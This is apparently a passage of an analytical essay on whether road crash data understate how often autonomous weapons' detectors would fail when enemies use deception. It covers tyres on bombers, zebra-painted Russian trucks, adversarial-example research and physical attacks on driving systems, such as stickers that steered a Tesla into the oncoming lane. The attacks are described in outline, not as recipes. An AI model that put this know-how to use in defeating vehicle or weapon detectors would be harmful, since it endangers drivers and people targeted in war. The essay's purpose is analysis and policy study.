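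Jamming and spoofing mostly cause failures outside the detector. A drone may detect a truck correctly but report it in the wrong place because a spoofed navigation signal has shifted the drone's calculated position by two kilometres. Object recognition worked in this case, so better training images would not prevent the error. The second step of the objection is therefore true of these methods too, but they add to a weapon's total failures without adding to its detector's.

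Jamming is one reason to put a detector on board a weapon, which in turn gives the other side a reason to change what the weapon's camera sees. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed developers towards drones that can work without a radio link, says Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 investigation republished by Modern Ghana. It has also pushed them back to an older solution, steering drones through fibre-optic cable. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine began using in spring 2026, relies on the Starlink satellite network to withstand jamming, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by The Telegraph.

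### Deception before machine learning

The best-known decoys are the inflatable Sherman tanks, dummy landing craft and fake aircraft that the Allies placed in south-east England before D-Day in 1944. They suggested an invasion at Calais and so kept German attention away from Normandy. These decoys had to deceive only humans, from the crews of reconnaissance aircraft to the generals who read their reports.

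Soldiers were deceiving sensors long before machine learning was used in them. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped sensors onto jungle trails to detect passing troops. Vietnamese fighters put bags of urine beside the sensors that detected human scent and played recordings of vehicles beside the microphones, and computer-directed bombers attacked forces that were not there. Each sensor measured something that usually accompanies soldiers, which the fighters could produce with no soldiers present. A modern image detector has the same kind of weakness, because it responds to pixel patterns that usually accompany a truck.

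The evidence on how much deception helps is imprecise. Robitaille quotes a 1999 US Army field manual on several American military studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which found that camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks", especially when the plan included decoys. The quotation gives no figure for the reduction. The only percentage Robitaille gives is a claim by China's People's Liberation Army that decoys can raise the survivability of forces and equipment by up to 40%. That is weak evidence, because the army is describing its own methods and "up to" gives only a maximum.

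In a NATO exercise in 1987, a decoy built to fool several kinds of sensor misled a helicopter pilot only 200 metres away and delayed him in identifying the real threats.

Decoys can also fail because they are badly placed. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Serbian army used various decoys, including inflatable bridges, to mislead NATO's air strikes. Some stood in places without roads or other infrastructure, which made them less credible. Robitaille does not count the strikes that the decoys drew, so the example shows what can give a decoy away more than how often decoys succeed. A human analyst can reject a bridge that connects to nothing, but a detector might accept it unless it has learned to expect a road from its training images, in which bridges nearly always join roads. Nobody seems to have tested this on the Kosovo decoys.

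This record matters to the objection because it provides a rough human baseline. Deception raised error rates when people did nearly all the identifying, so an autonomous weapon that falls for a decoy is not necessarily doing worse than a pilot would. The driving-crash analogy, however, compares a weapon with a car. For that comparison, it matters only that battlefields contain decoys and roads generally do not, whether a person or a machine is looking. Whether the weapon also does worse than a soldier depends on how many tricks fool machines but not people.

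### Tyres on bombers

The first widely noticed trick of that sort appeared around August 2023 at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Satellite images showed Tu-95 bombers with rows of old tyres on their wings, and tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including Su-34 strike aircraft. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with long-range drones, and one theory was that the tyres gave some physical protection. Another was that they confused missiles that find their targets by matching images. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* favoured the second theory at the time. It also noted that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature, but that nobody knew how well they worked.

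A year later, in September 2024, Schuyler Moore supported the theory at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. She called the tyres a classic unclassified example and said that if you are looking for a plane from above and someone puts tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

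Her quoted words describe what tyres do to computer-vision models, not what Russia ordered or intended, although The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents them as American confirmation of what Russia was trying to do. As a technologist in that position she probably had good grounds for the remark, but she gave no experiment or error rate, so it cannot be turned into an estimate.

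The War Zone and Moore were also discussing different technologies. The War Zone was considering weapons such as the Storm Shadow cruise missile and a land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune, which use infrared imaging. A seeker of this type compares its image with a library of stored references, a process that need not involve machine learning. Moore was talking about AI models and the datasets behind them. Tyres could hinder both, since they make the target's surface and outline differ from those in the seeker's references and the model's training images. But evidence that tyres work against one would not prove that they work against the other.

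At the same base, the Russians painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac, close to the real aircraft. A submarine's outline, with a fake sail structure on top, appeared at a naval base. The outlines were probably meant to lure missiles onto empty concrete. They are very cheap decoys, and they make tyres on the real aircraft more useful. In an invented example, a detector scores an uncovered bomber at 0.9 and a painted outline at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. If tyres lower the real bomber's score to 0.4, every threshold that accepts the bomber also accepts the outline, and a threshold of 0.45 selects only the outline. This effect may partly explain why the American studies found camouflage more effective when decoys accompanied it.

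Flat paint will not fool every sensor. David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone by itself, and that decoys now had to copy an aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it. Companies sell more elaborate decoys, such as Inflatech's copy of a rocket launcher, which combines synthetic silk with heat sources to mimic the original's radar echo and heat. According to Robitaille, conventional decoys cost between €30,000 and €150,000. That may be worth spending to divert a cruise missile, but it is too much to divert a Hornet, which reportedly costs $4,600 to $6,000. An army facing large numbers of cheap drones therefore has good reason to try less expensive methods, such as paint.

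### The striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes began to circulate on Telegram. Ukraine was then intensifying attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Vesti.bg reported that the number of these medium-range strikes had quadrupled between February and May, and Tochnyi, a group that analyses open-source evidence, located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May alone. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian report of 31 May, said the paint was meant to counter the optical systems of Hornet drones.

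The stripes cover almost all of each truck, including the wheels and tyres. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 1 June 2026) describes at least two patterns, one of roughly straight lines and another of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Some of the white paint appeared to be directly on top of the standard dark green.

Most writers compare the trucks with the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The artist Norman Wilkinson devised that scheme in 1917 to counter German submarines. A submarine's crew had to aim a torpedo where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived, so they estimated the ship's speed and heading by eye from cues such as the height of the masts. Dazzle paint made the estimate harder but did not hide the ship. It interfered with path prediction, one of the stages at which Uber's software went wrong in Tempe. The truck paint looks similar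 but is supposed to work at an earlier stage, by preventing the software from recognising a truck as a truck.

Evidence that the stripes are meant for machines comes mostly from pro-Russian bloggers and from outside experts who infer it. The inference is reasonable, because the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people than plain green does, and it is hard to see why anyone would apply them if people were the main concern. James Patton Rogers, a specialist in drone warfare at Cornell University, said the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting. Some Russian drones now carry similar patterns, presumably to avoid recognition by Ukrainian interceptor drones, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a licensed Spanish version of an article in The Economist.

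### Out of distribution

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the fullest explanation of why the stripes might work. He told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that dazzle paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. The enemy is causing distribution shift on purpose.

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that models learn to use features such as colours, patterns, textures and gradients. A model trained on pictures of Russian vehicles would probably depend to some extent on obvious cues such as forest green and the painted letter Z.

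Black and white stripes hide the truck's green paint and may cover the Z. They also add dozens of sharp edges, which can be stronger than the edges of the cab, the windows and the load bed. The model's score may fall only slightly if it has learned mostly from the truck's shape, but it may drop below the threshold if the model has learned mostly from colour and texture. The result depends on the training data, so it cannot be predicted from the paint alone.

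De Cubber adds that military developers have a reason not to make their detectors too flexible. A detector trained to target military buses should not also target school buses, so its target classes have to stay narrow. Narrow classes give civilians some protection, but they also make the detector more likely to miss a repainted truck. Road developers face much less of this conflict, because a car should stop for any truck, whatever its colour or owner.

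### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers can collect thousands of images of striped trucks and retrain the classifier on them, but the Russians can then change the pattern, making it necessary to retrain again. According to Infobae, striped trucks will start to appear in the training data anyway once they are common enough.

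Moore had described the same cycle in 2024. If it takes six months to adjust a model to tyres on aircraft wings, she said, the enemy can put something else there the next day, and the effort has gained very little. She wanted troops near the front to be able to label new images and have a model retrained on them without waiting for a distant development team.

The advantage depends heavily on which side changes faster. Suppose the drone's developers need *D* days to retrain the model and install it, and the truck's owners then need *R* days to notice and repaint. If the paint works fully until the update and not at all afterwards, it works for *D* / (*D* + *R*) of the time. With Moore's figures of about 180 days to retrain and one to respond, the paint works 99% of the time. If Ukraine could retrain overnight, as Project Maven's staff did in 2022, and the Russians took 30 days to repaint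 their trucks, it would work for one day in 31, or about 3% of the time. Real trucks do not all change colour on the same day, and a retrained model may still do worse on stripes than on plain green. But with a range this wide, a single test of a paint scheme would not settle its value in a war.

Neither side has published its *D* or *R*. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that speeds up the development of military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he would not comment on specifics. By July, Brave1 was telling The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than the Russians. If that is true, and means that *D* is smaller than *R*, the paint works less than half of the time. But Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so, and it offered no figures.

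Recent pictures showed a swirling pattern distinct from the earlier zebra stripes. RFE/RL suggested that the cycle might already have begun, but it is more likely that different units tried different designs. Newdick had reported both patterns by 1 June, only days after the first pictures appeared. For the cycle to have begun, Ukraine would have had to collect images, retrain its models and send them to the front in less than a week, and the Russians would then have had to notice.

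Developers might also escape the cycle by training a model on artificial images of the same truck in thousands of random colour schemes, so that paint stops being a useful cue and the model relies more on shape. Newdick notes that algorithms can train quickly in a digital environment, but that it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an unlimited supply of new patterns. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in the France 24 piece that a system trained too aggressively on a single pattern, such as stripes, might flag similar designs elsewhere, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

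Retraining could even make a striped truck easier to find than a green one until its crew repainted it. Hardly anything else on a battlefield looks like the stripes, so they become one of the best cues for a model that has learned them. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the pattern specifically.

### Doubts about the paint

A thermal camera records the heat of an engine or a body, which black-and-white paint may leave largely unchanged. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras. Marijan thinks the stripes would offer very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting. Newdick makes a similar point about infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. But Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says the paint might itself reduce the truck's heat signature or be combined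 with thermal camouflage.

How much a second camera helps the drone depends on how its software combines the two. If the software accepts a target when either camera detects one, the Russians have to fool both. If it requires the two to agree, as Tesla required of its camera and radar before the Williston crash, fooling one is enough to hide the target. Requiring agreement to avoid false alarms would therefore make the paint more effective. The Hornet's makers have not said publicly which rule it uses.

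The second reason for doubt is that human operators are still involved in drone strikes. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises the strikes and that AI may help with parts of the process. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a July note from Humphreys's own group, also describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. A person can easily see that a striped truck is a truck. Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication on military technology, wrote that the paint would have little effect once an operator had a truck in view, and that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice it.

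That argument is strong for the last part of an attack but weaker for the search before it. The Hornet's software can reportedly flag an object for the operator to select, after which the drone completes the attack by itself. One operator could supervise several drones this way, so if the software does not flag a striped truck, the operator may be watching another drone's video and never see it. Newdick presumes the Russians are hoping to escape the automated search rather than to confuse the drone in its final dive. A human check can remove a false alarm, which appears on the screen, but it helps much less against a miss unless the operator is also watching all the video.

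One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks said that Hornets use AI in the other part of the attack, the final phase of flight. In that phase the stripes could help the attacker. A program that follows an object already selected by a person does not have to identify it as a truck, and strong contrast may make the object easier to follow. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 also thought that breaking up the silhouette was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and that only combat experience would show whether it did.

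The paint is also easy for people to spot, so it makes most sense on roads far behind the front, where an automated search is more likely than a human observer to find the truck first. Where Ukrainian soldiers or drone pilots are watching directly, plain green is probably safer.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The reports up to July 2026 contain photographs, explanations and official statements, but no comparison of how often drones detect or hit striped and plain trucks. Counting destroyed trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because strikes were rising steeply for other reasons when the paint appeared, and units may have first striped the trucks that used the most dangerous roads. A fair comparison would need striped and plain trucks on the same routes in the same weeks, or the drone's actual model run on matching pictures of both. Ukraine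 could run the second test, but it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

### The same weakness as an odd road scene

The stripes are deliberate deception in the sense defined earlier, but no public evidence shows that they are also an optimised attack. To compute a pattern, the Russians would need the drone's model or a sufficiently similar one, and none of the accounts mentions either. The straight lines, the swirls and the white paint over old green look more like improvisation. Researchers do compute camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), for instance, presents patterns optimised against detectors but limited to colours and shapes close to ordinary military camouflage. As far as anyone knows, the striped trucks rely only on models' general tendency to do badly on images unlike their training data.

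An odd road scene can trigger the same weakness by accident. Car makers often cover test vehicles in zebra-like patterns to hide new designs from competitors and photographers. If an automated car failed to recognise one of these vehicles on a public road, the unusual input would be unplanned, because the pattern was meant to confuse people. But the pixels and the detector's error might be nearly the same as for a Russian truck. Crash evidence about unfamiliar vehicles is therefore relevant to at least this type of deception, perhaps more so than the objection suggests.

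A detector's weakness may be no greater in war than on the road, but the inputs that expose it will be far more common. Zebra-striped prototype cars are rare, and their makers do not change the pattern when a robotaxi company retrains its software. An army can put stripes on every truck it owns, send those trucks along the roads that drones search, and change the pattern when it stops working.

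## Average error, sought-out error and what a crash rate measures

The objection's third step is that inputs chosen to cause failures cause more of them than inputs nobody chose. An army that repaints its trucks assumes the same thing. One version of this claim is true by definition, but the fourth step, that crash evidence understates how often a weapon's detector would fail, needs a stronger version. Whether that version is true depends on quantities that the definition doesn't settle.

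### Two error rates

A detector's average error is the share of scenes it gets wrong in a large collection where each kind of scene is as common as it is when nobody interferes. An opponent can change each scene in any way within their means, for instance by repainting a truck, parking it under a tree or waiting until dusk. The sought-out error is the share of scenes for which at least one of the opponent's options makes the detector wrong.

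Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the detector is wrong about scene *x* and 0 if it is right, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of scenes the opponent could substitute for *x*.

- Average error = the mean of *e*(*x*) over natural scenes.
- Sought-out error = the mean, over the same scenes, of the largest value of *e* anywhere in *A*(*x*).

If doing nothing is among the opponent's options, *x* itself belongs to *A*(*x*), so the largest value of *e* in the set cannot be lower than *e*(*x*). That holds for every scene and therefore for the mean. The sought-out error can equal the average error or exceed it, but it cannot be lower. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) states this relation for small changes to an input, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) turns it into an equation:

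sought-out error = average error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of scenes that the detector gets right unaltered but that the opponent could change to cause an error. The objection depends on its size, but the inequality guarantees only that it is not negative. For a detector with an average error of 2%, the boundary error is zero if the opponent can change only number plates and the detector ignores them. If the opponent can hide every truck in a barn, the same detector's sought-out error for misses approaches 100%.

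The inequality also compares one detector with itself on one set of scenes, whereas the fourth step compares a car's detector on roads with a weapon's detector on a battlefield. Under the definitions, a good military detector over open desert could make fewer errors, even counting those caused by decoys, than a poor car detector in city traffic. Doing nothing may not even be an option in the sense the inequality requires, because war can force vehicles into scenes that are easier than average for the detector. This probably happened to the Russian tanks that drove towards Kyiv in a long column in 2022.

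The definition also assumes an opponent who always finds a change that works, if there is one. Real opponents have to guess, and a bad guess can help the detector. If a crew paints stripes on its green truck after the other side has retrained its detector on stripes, the truck may be easier to detect than if they had left it green. The error rate under actual deception can therefore fall below the average error, although the sought-out error cannot. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst case as too conservative for a related reason, and proposes a standard between the average and the worst case that tolerates errors on a small proportion of possible changes. That standard may better fit an enemy who can try a few paint schemes but cannot search thoroughly.

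### How far apart the two rates can be

The clearest measurements come from image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture without drawing boxes around objects. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 trained models with random changes to the pixels and with attacks computed to find the most damaging change. The table gives the results for three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as truck, ship and frog.

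| How they trained the network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct after small random changes | Correct under the strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| On computed attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

The third column counts only pictures that the network got right before the change, so it can exceed the second. Someone who tested the ordinary network with random changes alone would conclude that such changes cause an error about 2% of the time, but an attacker who could alter every pixel would fool the network every time.

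Training with random noise is roughly like driving more miles and learning from them. It removed more than half of the errors under random changes but did nothing against the strongest attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the same pattern from earlier work. Training on attacks did help, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 percentage points. Under random changes four times as large, the network trained on attacks also stayed right about 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary network. Preparing a military detector for deception might therefore also help it cope with some accidents.

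Even the 46.3% may be too generous, because attack programs search for a limited number of steps and a better program might find errors that they missed. Measuring the true worst case would mean checking every permitted change, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that a tiny picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10<sup>200</sup> slightly altered versions.

A larger problem is that few real opponents would attack this way. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" in which the attacker must make tiny changes to a given picture. They proposed classifying attackers by what they want, what they know about the model and what they are free to change. An army cannot adjust single pixels in an enemy drone's video, but it can make large, obvious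 changes to its own truck as long as the truck still drives. The 0% in the table therefore does not predict results for painted vehicles, though it does show that a low average error offers no protection by itself.

### Whether accidents reveal the weakness

The driving-crash analogy would be more useful if a detector's accidental failures gave some indication of how it would fare against an opponent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that at least one kind of accidental failure does.

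They treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the space has 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the pictures the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Random noise with standard deviation *σ* in each dimension moves the picture to a random point nearby, and with probability *μ* that point lies on the wrong side. The distance *d* from the original picture to its nearest error is then

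*d* = −*σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33, so *d* is about 0.23. A typical noisy version of the picture lies much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. If 1% of random changes of size 5.5 cause an error, in other words, there must be an error more than 20 times closer. Random noise rarely finds it because noise spreads its effect over thousands of directions, and only one direction leads straight to the boundary.

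Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but most of the pictures Ford and colleagues tested fell close to the prediction. They conclude that a model will not be secure against worst-case inputs until it is perfect on randomly corrupted ones. This gives the analogy some support, because if a detector keeps failing on odd scenes that nobody arranged, an opponent who looks for failures will probably find some.

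The link weakens as the accidental distortions become more realistic. When contrast was reduced most severely, the network trained on attacks was right 55% of the time, against about 86% for the ordinary network. It also did worse in fog. Both conditions are closer to what a weapon's camera would see than random specks are. In a separate network for handwritten digits, training on attacks improved resistance to small changes but not to noise.

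Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, showed that the absence of accidents is much less informative than their presence. They tested ResNet50, a standard network trained on ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, and fooled it on 94.2% of the test pictures with a small computed change. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable picture, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. Only 2.5% of those pictures were misclassified at least once. In the same test on networks that told pairs of German traffic signs apart, 77% of pictures were vulnerable, and 36% of those were misclassified at least once under the random changes.

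The sign pictures are smaller, 30 pixels across instead of 224, which probably explains some of the difference. Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found that linear classifiers can withstand more random noise than computed change, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of pixel values.

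The third step still holds after these results, but they give no way to quantify it. Ford and colleagues' formula needs an observed error rate, and 2,000 trials produced no errors on most of the vulnerable ResNet50 pictures. In the table above, a difference of two percentage points under random changes corresponded to a difference of 46 points under attack. The ratio between average and sought-out error is not fixed, so even an exact error rate from the road could not be scaled up to a military one.

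### Three calculations

The following illustrations use invented numbers. They show which quantities decide the size of the gap.

**Illustration 1: a search in advance.** Suppose each paint scheme has an independent 0.1% chance of making a detector miss a truck. A crew that picks one scheme blindly has that same 0.1% chance of success. An army that first tries 1,000 schemes finds at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. With 3,000 schemes the probability is 95%, although the detector's error rate on a randomly chosen scheme is still 0.1%.

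The calculation assumes that the army can run every scheme through the detector, or through a copy that fails on the same schemes, and see the result. A captured drone might allow this. Without feedback, an army that put 1,000 different schemes on 1,000 trucks would hide about one of them and would not know which. The calculation also assumes that the schemes are independent, but 1,000 slightly different zebra patterns may amount to only a few independent trials. Finally, it assumes that a scheme that fools the detector once will fool it again from another angle on another day.

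An organised search can find a failure in far fewer attempts than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for rare failures in a program that drove a simulated racing car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. Random testing typically needed about 1,000 runs to find one, and their search needed about five. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the figures were 110,000 and 33. The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

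Their search learned from weaker versions of the same program, saved during training, which failed more often and in similar ways. An enemy might be able to use last year's version of a drone in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the method does not work if the newer version fails in entirely different situations.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying situations in which the program had failed during training, which resembles Manaugh's suggestion of learning from a crash how to confuse a robot. Replaying them cut the number of runs typically needed to find a humanoid failure to about 10,000, but in driving, none of the few old failures they could reuse still caused a crash. An opponent who copies a published accident may likewise find that the developers have already fixed the flaw that caused it.

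Their search chose only among starting conditions that random testing could have produced. An army may therefore be able to raise a detector's failure rate just by choosing the road, the time of day and the weather, without painting anything.

In a second hypothetical example, a detector misses 2% of undisguised vehicles. The enemy disguises 40% of its vehicles, and the detector misses half of those. The overall miss rate is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%, more than ten times the original rate. The developers then retrain the detector on pictures of the disguise, and it misses 10% of disguised vehicles instead of half. The overall miss rate falls to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

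The same detector program, facing the same enemy, could have either error rate depending on the month. If the enemy keeps changing its disguise and each phase lasts equally long, the average is 13.2%. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters because an attacker who has to go first produces a recognisable set of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker can see the finished model and then respond, the defender has no fixed set of inputs to learn from. An attacker who has painted on a disguise is committed to it for as long as repainting takes, so a detector that its developers can update within days has an advantage over one sealed inside a stored missile.

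In Illustration 3, a detector finds 98% of real targets but also accepts 90% of decoys. In an area with 100 of each, it reports 98 real targets and 90 decoys, so 52% of its reports are of real targets. With ten decoys instead of 100, it would report only nine decoys, and 92% of its reports would be of real targets.

The detector missed 2% of targets and was equally easy to fool in both cases, but the enemy made its reports less reliable by buying more decoys. On roads, vans with photographs of cyclists on them are rare compared with real cyclists, and nobody adds more of them in response to a car's software. A developer who tested this detector on roads could therefore describe it accurately and still not know what share of its reports would be correct in a war.

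### The same stripes on a circus truck

Suppose a circus and an army own the same model of truck and paint it with the same black and white stripes. From the same height and in the same light, the two trucks produce the same pixels, so if the detector gives one a score of 0.3, it also gives the other 0.3.

By Gilmer and colleagues' definition, only the army's truck is an adversarial example. They apply the term broadly to any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and they say the label depends on who supplied the input rather than on any special feature of it.

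Like the zebra-striped prototype cars, one circus truck barely changes the average error, but an army can put the same pattern on every truck and choose when and where it appears. If the army sends its trucks out in poor light, on the road to an ammunition depot, each missed truck does the other side more harm than a missed circus truck would. An average that counts every scene equally would understate that harm even if it included the right number of striped trucks.

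Repeating the same pattern also makes a detector's failures dependent on one another. If a detector misses each truck with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. But if ten trucks have the same stripes and the model cannot recognise a truck with those stripes, all ten may get through, and so may ten more that pass another drone running the same model. Scharre similarly worries that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may be present in every other weapon of its type. Robotaxis in a fleet also share a model, but no one deliberately exposes them all to the same difficult truck.

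### What crashes per mile count

The argument so far assumes that road data give a detector's average error rate, but the usual crash statistic, crashes per mile, doesn't measure that. For an error in recognizing an object to cause a crash, the object generally has to be in the car's path, the error has to last long enough to matter, and the planning software, the brakes and other people have to fail to prevent the collision.

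Cars with very different detection error rates can have the same crash rate. In an invented example, a car passes 200 relevant objects per mile and misses one in 1,000 of them for long enough to matter, or one every five miles. Only one miss in 10,000 leads to a crash, because most missed objects are on the pavement or in another lane, so the car crashes once per 50,000 miles. A detector ten times worse would produce the same crash rate if its car drove on roads where a miss was ten times less likely to end in a collision. This may partly explain why Uber's crash record gave so little warning before Tempe.

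Many crashes also involve no recognition error. The shares in Cummings's table show how crashes divide among causes, not how often each kind of error occurs. Half of all crashes could follow false alarms whether false alarms occurred every mile or every thousand miles.

For a weapon, the nearest equivalent would be the share of its engagements directed at the wrong thing. The Patriot system's record in 2003 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Its two attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Scharre also notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same war, with 60 Patriot batteries deployed, which makes the rate about one attack in 20,000 flights. An official task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units "in the millions". If there were two million, the rate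 was one in a million.

All three figures describe the same two disasters. Crashes per mile are more like the second or third figure, because most miles, like most flights near a Patriot battery, involve no decision that could kill someone. Comparing a car's rate per mile with a weapon's rate per engagement would make the car look far safer even if their detectors were equally good.

Weapons will also provide fewer observations than cars. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that will accept no more than one failure in 100 million miles. Random testing would need to cover at least 100 million miles to give reasonable confidence that the car meets that standard. Two errors in 11 engagements, treated as independent trials, are compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 52%.

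A search like theirs can reduce the number of trials and still recover the average error. The tester picks difficult cases, then weights each result by how often that case occurs naturally. In simulated driving, this produced an estimate within a factor of three after 750 runs instead of 11,000. The simulator supplied the natural frequencies. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for when they are unknown. Predicting battlefield failures from road crashes would require the opposite conversion, with weights for how often an enemy will choose each scene, and the enemy can change those choices after reading the estimate.

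### Why crashes may also overstate the danger

Weapons also have some advantages over cars, and these push against the fourth step.

A weapon looking for trucks can often hold fire when it is unsure and wait for a better view, but a car in traffic can hit something or be hit whether it continues, swerves or brakes. In the decoy illustration, suppose the designers raise the detector's threshold until it accepts only 20 of the 100 decoys and 70 of the 100 real targets. Then 78% of its reports are real instead of 52%, but it misses 30 real targets instead of two. Holding fire therefore reduces false alarms but helps an enemy that is trying to hide. It also fails when the detector is confident and wrong, as in the Air Force's missile-recognition trial.

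Some weapons cannot safely wait either. In one of the Patriot attacks, the system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. If the aircraft had really been a missile, a crew that held fire would have risked being hit.

Human review can remove errors before they do harm. In the original illustration, a reviewer who rejected 80% of the 90 decoys and no real targets would leave 18 decoys, and 84% of the remaining reports would be real. People in the loop did not prevent either Patriot attack, but Scharre argues that they kept the errors from multiplying by regaining control and stopping the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects less from supervision, arguing in its report that short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, turn human approval into rubber-stamping. In the illustration, a reviewer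 who approved every report would leave the share of real targets at 52%.

Robotaxis also have human help, so human review would make the crash record overstate how often autonomous weapons would fail only if a weapon's supervisors caught a larger share of its errors than remote staff catch of a car's. The supervisors would probably have less time and a worse view than the remote staff.

Weapons can also have short missions in places their users choose, while a robotaxi has to deal with whatever a city presents all year. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, such as attacks on military vehicles or under the sea where no civilians were present, if they restricted the operation enough in time and space. Suppose an unusual input that could cause a serious error turns up by chance once every 100 hours. A robotaxi that works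 4,000 hours a year would meet about 40, while a weapon that searches for 20 minutes would have about a 1 in 300 chance of meeting one.

A short mission protects a weapon only against meeting unusual inputs by accident. If an enemy can guess which road the weapon will search and puts the deception there, the length of the mission hardly matters. The protection also shrinks as the number of weapons grows. A thousand weapons launched together, each searching for 20 minutes, accumulate 333 hours of searching and would meet about three of those unusual inputs. If they all share a flaw that the enemy has already found, most of them could fail before anyone has time to recall the rest.

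## Deliberate attacks on driving systems

The objection's fifth step is that physical research on adversarial examples can measure how much more often detectors fail under deception than by accident. Roads are a good place to start checking this claim because researchers have attacked the same kinds of systems whose accidental failures appear in crash reports. Their results range from complete success to complete failure. Much of this variation depends on whether they counted a wrong label on a single image as a success or required a car to do something dangerous.

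### Early demonstrations

In the best-known attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues computed patterns that make a program read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and printed some of them as stickers that could pass for graffiti. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes steering a Tesla into the oncoming lane with a few stickers on the road. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reports that a strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign made a Tesla speed up. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues attacked driving systems with "phantoms", flat pictures that they projected onto the road or hid in an advertisement on a screen.

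| Attack | System | Setting | Success rate | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered stop sign | Sign classifiers that the researchers had trained | Phone camera on a car approaching at up to 20 mph | On the main classifier, 84.8% of sampled frames with stickers and 100% with a full-size poster | The label only |
| Stickers on the road | Tesla Autopilot, 2018 software | An intersection, with automatic steering on | None given | The car entered the oncoming lane |
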